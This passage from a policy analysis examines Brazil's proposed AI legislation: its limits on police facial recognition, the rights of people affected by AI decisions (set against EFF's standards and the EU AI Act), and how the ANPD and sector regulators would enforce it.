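On 26 November 2025, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the bill's rapporteur in the Chamber, called the Senate's text "too restrictive". He said it would not be possible to restrict facial recognition because this would affect essential sectors such as public security. The coalition and the campaign replied on 18 December in the statement Transparência Brasil published. They asked him to reconsider and to add controls and limits to the bill.

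They argued that comparing everyone's face with criminal databases treats the whole population as suspects and so violates the presumption of innocence. They also warned that the state may owe compensation for wrongful arrests. They pointed out that the LGPD's principles, including the rule that data processing must not exceed what its purpose requires, still apply to public security. The ANPD took the same view in a 2023 technical note.

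Their request was more modest than earlier ones. In a July 2024 letter covered by Biometric Update, the coalition wanted the bill to ban police facial recognition outright. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) had already proposed changes to Article 13 that May, citing violations of the rights of marginalised groups. The coalition may have asked for less in December 2025 because by then it was defending regulation itself against a rapporteur who wanted less of it.

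Ribeiro has not published new wording, but the Chamber has acted on another bill. PL 1828/2023, by deputy Rodrigo Gambale, began as a proposal to authorise facial recognition cameras in stations, trains, streets and public offices. The Chamber approved an urgency request for it on 26 August 2025 and appointed a new rapporteur, Isnaldo Bulhões Jr., in April 2026, according to the agenda of the Câmara dos Deputados (2026).

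Bulhões's version would permit cameras in all those places but prohibit mass surveillance and require human intervention, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara pode votar projeto que regulamenta uso de câmeras de reconhecimento facial* (2026), published before the vote. Checking every passer-by against a list seems hard to distinguish from mass surveillance, so a lot would depend on how courts interpret the term. His version is stricter than the Senate's AI bill on searches for missing people, though. A relative or a competent authority would have to formally request the search, which would have a fixed duration, and auditors would have to be able to check it.

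PL 1828 has since gone to the Senate, where it was awaiting referral on 1 September 2026, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 1828, de 2023* (2026). If both PL 1828 and the AI bill pass, police will probably rely on whichever is more permissive, and they could argue that a specific law on facial recognition overrides a general one on AI. Congress should state in the text which law prevails.

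### EFF on biometric surveillance and Córtex

EFF is not known to have signed any letter on this part of the bill. The December 2025 statement carries only the names of the coalition and the campaign. But EFF's call for states to reject facial recognition is stricter than the Senate text, and EFF has long campaigned for a ban on government use of the technology in the United States.

Part of the reasoning comes from the scope of the 2024 report, in which Alimonti and Alcântara count the recognition of biometric data, online or offline, as a determination that affects rights. They also generally include state surveillance that relies on AI. Under this approach, the state has to justify the scan itself, including its effect on the many people who never trigger an alert. EFF also stresses the right to informational self-determination, which the Inter-American Court recently recognised as a right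 in itself. That right lets people decide when and how far to reveal aspects of their private lives, which they don't get to do when cameras scan them in a public square.

EFF's test of necessity and proportionality would rule out Article 13's exception for warrants, and EFF's rejection of facial recognition appears to rule out the other three exceptions too. A government that accepted the test but not EFF's rejection of facial recognition could still defend a short search for a kidnapped child.

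In its launch post, EFF comments specifically on only one Brazilian police system, Córtex, and the state databases it links. EFF criticised the system's poor controls and wide reach, and noted that news reports had "once again flagged the problems and perils". Item VII would not address these problems where Córtex finds people through records, because the ban covers only biometric recognition.

The high-risk list might help. When police use Córtex to find patterns and behavioural profiles in large data sets, it would fit the entry for crime analysis. The agency would then have to carry out an impact assessment and log each use, which would directly address the poor controls. But an officer who looks up one person's movements isn't searching for a pattern, so the agency could argue that the lookup is not a high-risk use. Such lookups are also the easiest way to misuse the system, for example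 to follow a journalist or a former partner.

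## The rights of affected people and the bodies that would enforce them

Article 5 of the Senate text gives three rights to anyone affected by an AI system, whatever its risk class. Article 6 adds three more for people affected by high-risk systems.

| Right | Article | Systems | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| To know that one is dealing with an AI system | 5, I | All | Excludes systems used only for cybersecurity and cyberdefence |
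| Privacy and data protection | 5, II | All | Mostly refers to rights in existing law |
| Non-discrimination and correction of bias | 5, III | All | Covers only "unlawful or abusive" discrimination |
| Explanation of a decision, recommendation or prediction | 6, I | High risk | Trade secrets |
| To contest the result and request a review | 6, II | High risk | The state of the technology |
| Human review of decisions | 6, III | High risk | Context, risk and the state of the technology |

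Data Privacy Brasil quoted this wording in its September 2025 proposals to the Chamber. The articles on how people would use the rights appear here as they stood in the draft Gomes presented on 3 December 2024. According to Zanatta and Rielli, the committee did not change the chapter on rights in the final stage.

Under Article 7, explanations must be free, in simple language and given within a reasonable time. The ANPD would set the deadlines. Article 8 requires human overseers who can understand a high-risk system and intervene in it, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Article 11 lets people complain to the regulator or go to court, alone or collectively. In a suit for damages, the judge must reverse the burden of proof under Article 37 when the victim is in a weak position or when the way the system works makes proof too burdensome. That rule may help people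 more than several of the listed rights, because outsiders can rarely show why a model produced a particular result.

### What changed after 2023

The 2023 bill did not limit these rights to a list of high-risk uses. AGORA's English text gives every affected person a right to an explanation. People could also contest a decision and request human intervention if the decision had legal effects or significantly affected their interests. Under the Senate text, someone harmed by a system that is not high risk can rely only on Article 5 and existing law, mainly the LGPD. The LGPD lets people request a review of decisions made solely by automated means, but since a presidential veto in 2019, it has not required a human to do the review.

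The right to an explanation also became vaguer. The 2023 bill set a deadline of fifteen days, extendable once, and listed what the explanation had to contain: the system's logic, how much it contributed to the decision, the data and their source, the criteria, and how to contest the result. The Senate text requires "sufficient, adequate and intelligible" information and leaves the details to regulation. It also omits the 2023 bill's express right to contest conclusions based on statistically unreliable methods, and its requirement that a human make the final decision when the effects would be hard to reverse or could endanger someone's life.

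The Senate text also makes a less visible change to the definition of indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages a group, as scoring applicants by postcode might. In the 2023 bill, such a rule was discriminatory unless it had a reasonable and legitimate justification. In the Senate text, it is discriminatory only if it is also "abusive or unlawful", which is nearly circular. Under the earlier wording, the company had to justify its rule, but a company could now argue that the victim must prove the rule is abusive.

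It was sensible to narrow the 2023 right to an explanation somewhat, because it had no threshold and nobody needs a formal explanation of why an app recommended a film. But the Senate could have used the same bill's threshold for contesting decisions, which was based on the effect on the person.

Workers lost specific protections too. Gomes rejected two amendments that would have guaranteed human review of automated disciplinary measures and dismissals, and a commentary in Brasil de Fato lists the lack of this guarantee among the bill's setbacks. The loss is limited, because dismissals are on the high-risk list and so are already subject to human review under Article 6. Workers also lost the right to take part in impact assessments, according to Zanatta and Rielli, and they have no similar substitute for it.

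Civil society groups want the Chamber to restore some of this. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) proposed a right to human determination, review and participation in decisions by AI systems generally. Data Privacy Brasil would add a right for affected people to take part in preliminary and impact assessments, directly or through organisations that represent them. It also proposes rights to object to the use of personal data for training AI and to be free from abusive manipulation.

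### What EFF asks of public bodies

In its launch post for the 2024 report, EFF asks public bodies to give a "clear, reasoned, and coherent justification" for each decision they base on an algorithm. It wants governments to disclose the categories of data a system processes, its performance figures, details of its training and test data, and what the humans and the machine each contribute to a decision. EFF says people must be able to challenge decisions through accessible legal mechanisms, get meaningful human review, and find out what data the state holds about them, where it came from and how the state processes it. It also says marginalised groups must have a say in how the state develops and uses these systems, and warns against treating consultation as a box-checking exercise.

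The bill comes closest to these standards on human review. Article 23 of the December draft (Article 22 in the November text) requires public bodies to guarantee citizens an explanation and a review by the competent official when a high-risk system's decision has relevant legal effects or significantly affects them. This review may not be meaningful, however. Article 8 should ensure that some officials understand the system, but nothing in the draft stops officials from reviewing their own decisions.

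The bill is further from EFF's standards on disclosure, because it subjects explanations and published assessments to trade secrecy. Tomás Pomar gives an example of the problem in a collection of statements that EFF published with its report. His organisation, the Argentine digital rights group ODIA, won a court case over facial recognition in Buenos Aires, but the manufacturer still refuses to show the system's datasets. Performance figures can usually be published without revealing the designs that companies have a legitimate interest in protecting, and a government can make disclosure a condition of purchase.

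EFF also wants governments to disclose, without being asked, which systems they use and with what results. Its review of 2024 highlights Chile's repository of public algorithms and cites research that found 113 government systems in use in Colombia. The public database in Article 44 of Brazil's bill would be comparable, but would cover only high-risk systems.

### A refused benefit

Brazil has already used automated systems to refuse social benefits. In EFF's collection, Clarice Tavares of the research centre InternetLab describes how the Emergency Aid programme, which paid cash to people during the Covid-19 pandemic, automatically rejected some applicants because of inconsistencies in their records. No human made the decision, and applicants had no administrative procedure for challenging it.

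Suppose a woman applies for a similar benefit today. Software checks her application against several state databases, finds an old record that shows her as employed, and gives her a low score, so the agency refuses her. Both the Senate text and the EU AI Act classify software as high risk if it assesses eligibility for social assistance.

| What she wants | Senate text | EFF's standards | Article 86 of the EU AI Act |
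|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the refusal | An explanation in simple language, subject to trade secrets | A clear, reasoned and coherent justification | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| A human to reconsider it | Yes, the competent official | Yes, and the review must be meaningful | No |
| The record behind the score | Through the LGPD | Yes, with its source and how the state used it | No, but EU data protection law gives access |
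| The system's performance figures | No clear right | Yes | No |
| A say in the system's design | Only if regulators require public participation | Yes, for the groups affected | No |

Under the Senate text, she could ask why the agency refused her, learn about the old record, correct it under the LGPD and have an official review her case. If that failed, she could complain to the regulator or sue. Her main problem would be the wait, because the bill itself sets no deadline for the explanation or the review and she has no income in the meantime. The agency might also argue that its software is a fixed formula rather than AI, or that the score did not influence the official who signed the refusal.

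Neither argument would help the agency under EFF's standards, which cover simple formulas and systems that only support a decision. The standards would also let her find out whether the software often makes this mistake, which matters to everyone else with an old record. But they are an interpretation of human rights law, so she would have to persuade a Brazilian court to accept them.

Article 86 would give her less than the Senate text does. It covers only explanations, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide them. She would have to seek human intervention under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which provides it for certain decisions based solely on automated processing. An agency could once have easily avoided that rule by having an official sign the refusal. That became harder in 2023, when the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself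 be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

### The ANPD, the sector regulators and fines

Zanatta and Rielli report that in mid-2024 senators abandoned an early plan for a single AI regulator in favour of the SIA, which companies in many industries preferred because it avoided concentrating power in a new agency. The SIA would consist of the ANPD, the sector regulators, a council for cooperation among regulators and a committee of experts. The sector regulators include the Central Bank and the agencies for telecommunications, health products, aviation and electricity.

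The ANPD would coordinate the other enforcement bodies but would not be their superior. Under Article 46, it would work with them on binding general rules about what organisations must publish, how they assess impacts and how they report serious incidents. Article 48 leaves specific rules, supervision and punishment to the sector regulators in their own fields, and Article 47 gives the ANPD full powers over economic activities that have no regulator. For example, the Central Bank would supervise a bank's fraud detection software, and the ANPD would presumably supervise hiring software. Article 49 also lets the ANPD audit high-risk systems and accredit researchers to examine data.

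The maximum fine is R$50 million per infraction and, for a company, up to 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil, according to BMA's summary of the 2023 bill. The Senate text keeps these figures. The wording suggests that R$50 million is the cap even when 2% would be more. If so, any group with Brazilian revenue above R$2.5 billion would pay less than 2%. R$50 million is a small sum for the largest technology companies. For prohibited uses, the EU AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies.

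Fines are a poor way to discipline the state because taxpayers bear the cost, so the duties in Article 23 matter more. These include logging use and publishing assessments, and they also apply to private companies that run public services and to the legislature and courts in their administrative work. Public bodies would have to make existing high-risk systems comply within a period set by the ANPD.

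### PL 6237/2025

The SIA would be open to legal challenge because a senator's bill would create it, and under Brazil's constitution only the president may initiate laws that create or organise executive bodies. A company facing a fine could ask a court to strike the system down on that ground. This is probably the main reason the government sent the Chamber a separate bill, PL 6237/2025, on 8 December 2025. Ministers put the matter more mildly in the bill's explanatory statement, calling it necessary and timely for the executive to propose how it will organise itself for the tasks that PL 2338 would bring. Marques Junior (2025) reproduces the bill and the statement in *Indicação nº 121/2025*, a referral to a committee of the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers.

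Besides repairing the SIA's design, the government's bill changes it by placing a new Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence (CBIA) at the top. The council would consist of the heads of up to five ministries and the head of the ANPD. It would approve strategic guidelines for regulation, which the ANPD and the sector regulators would implement. It could also require these regulators to consider updating the high-risk list.

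The bill also replaces the council of regulators with an advisory committee that includes businesses and people affected by AI. Gomes had rejected an amendment to give business confederations three seats in the SIA, arguing that the system existed to coordinate public bodies. Seats for affected people are a step towards the participation EFF wants, though the committee could only advise.

Digital Policy Alert's *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation, and Governance* (2025) lists the bill as under deliberation in the Chamber and records no step after its introduction. If Congress passes both bills, it will have to reconcile their different versions of the SIA.

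### Independence, resources and power over the state

In its review of 2024, EFF argues that digital government needs transparency and privacy guarantees "backed by equipped and empowered oversight authorities". It cites Mexico as a state neglecting this, because the new government was expanding digital services while moving to close INAI, its transparency and data protection institute. INAI closed in 2025, and a ministry took over much of its work. Mexico's constitution had guaranteed INAI's autonomy, a stronger protection than the ANPD has.

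The ANPD's formal independence has nonetheless grown. Marques Junior notes that it is now a regulatory agency, which under Brazilian law gives it autonomy over its decisions and finances. PL 6237 would put some of that independence at risk, because the CBIA's guidelines would govern when regulators may relax or waive companies' duties, and the council's members could include ministries whose own systems the ANPD is supposed to check. Congress could keep the council but limit it to industrial and research policy, which ministers have every right to decide.

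At the Chamber's seminar in Fortaleza, one participant suggested bringing the state data companies Serpro and Dataprev into the SIA, according to Carneiro and Fernandes's summary. This would also threaten independence, because Dataprev checked applicants' eligibility for Emergency Aid and would be joining the system that supervises work like its own. It could advise the SIA without becoming a member.

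The ANPD would have to write rules, run a database, audit systems and regulate every economic activity that has no regulator of its own, on top of its work on data protection and a 2025 law on children's safety online. PL 6237 provides no staff or money for this. Data Privacy Brasil already thinks the ANPD has done too little about large companies that train AI on their users' data. The EU AI Act requires member states to give their authorities adequate staff, money and equipment, and to report on this every two years. A similar clause in Brazil would not guarantee the ANPD a budget, but the reports would make a shortage easier to see.

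The design is weakest where the state uses AI. Article 49 lets the ANPD ask public bodies at any time about their AI systems and the data they use, and then issue a technical opinion, which an agency could ignore. The ANPD's full powers under Article 47 extend only to economic activities, which are unlikely to include paying social benefits. The December draft also defines sector authorities to include federal bodies that regulate areas of government activity and leaves the list to a decree, so a ministry could end up supervising its own benefits software.

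PL 6237, the government's bill, fixes part of this. It extends the ANPD's residual powers to "economic and social activities", which could cover benefits, and has the ANPD monitor the transparency of high-risk systems in federal bodies, a task the December draft left to the federal executive. The bill is weaker in other respects. It limits the ANPD's questions to high-risk systems and appears to confine its audits to areas without a sector regulator. The monitoring would also leave out states and cities, which run most policing and schools.

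### Sector regulators or a central body

Sector regulators know their markets and already have inspectors. A health regulator can judge the safety of a diagnostic tool far better than a data protection authority can, and a bank that answers to one supervisor avoids conflicting orders. The ANPD (2024) itself supported a hybrid system in May 2024, in which it would be the central coordinator of the sector regulators. Two senators thought even the ANPD's residual powers concentrated too much authority. Gomes kept these powers but clarified that they only fill gaps.

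Data Privacy Brasil argues for a stronger central authority. It expects the current division of powers to produce contradictory rules and leave some sectors waiting longer than others for enforcement. It would let the ANPD set parameters that bind the sector regulators, review their decisions on what counts as high risk, and have the final administrative say on what the law means. This would also help affected people, who could go to one authority without first working out which regulator covers their case.

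Zanatta and Rielli describe the EU's model as more centralised than Brazil's, as does Data Privacy Brasil's report on the 2025 hearings. That is true mainly of general-purpose AI models, which the European Commission's AI Office supervises. National authorities enforce most of the other rules, including those on benefits software, and financial supervisors generally oversee the AI that banks use. The EU is stricter about who supervises high-risk systems used by the police, border agencies and courts. The supervisor must be a data protection authority or a body subject to the same conditions of independence.

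Brazil could divide the work in a similar way. Sector regulators are a good choice for banks, aircraft and medical devices, where they are separate from the companies they supervise. Government agencies need an outside supervisor, and the ANPD is the obvious candidate, provided Congress lets it order an agency to suspend an AI system.
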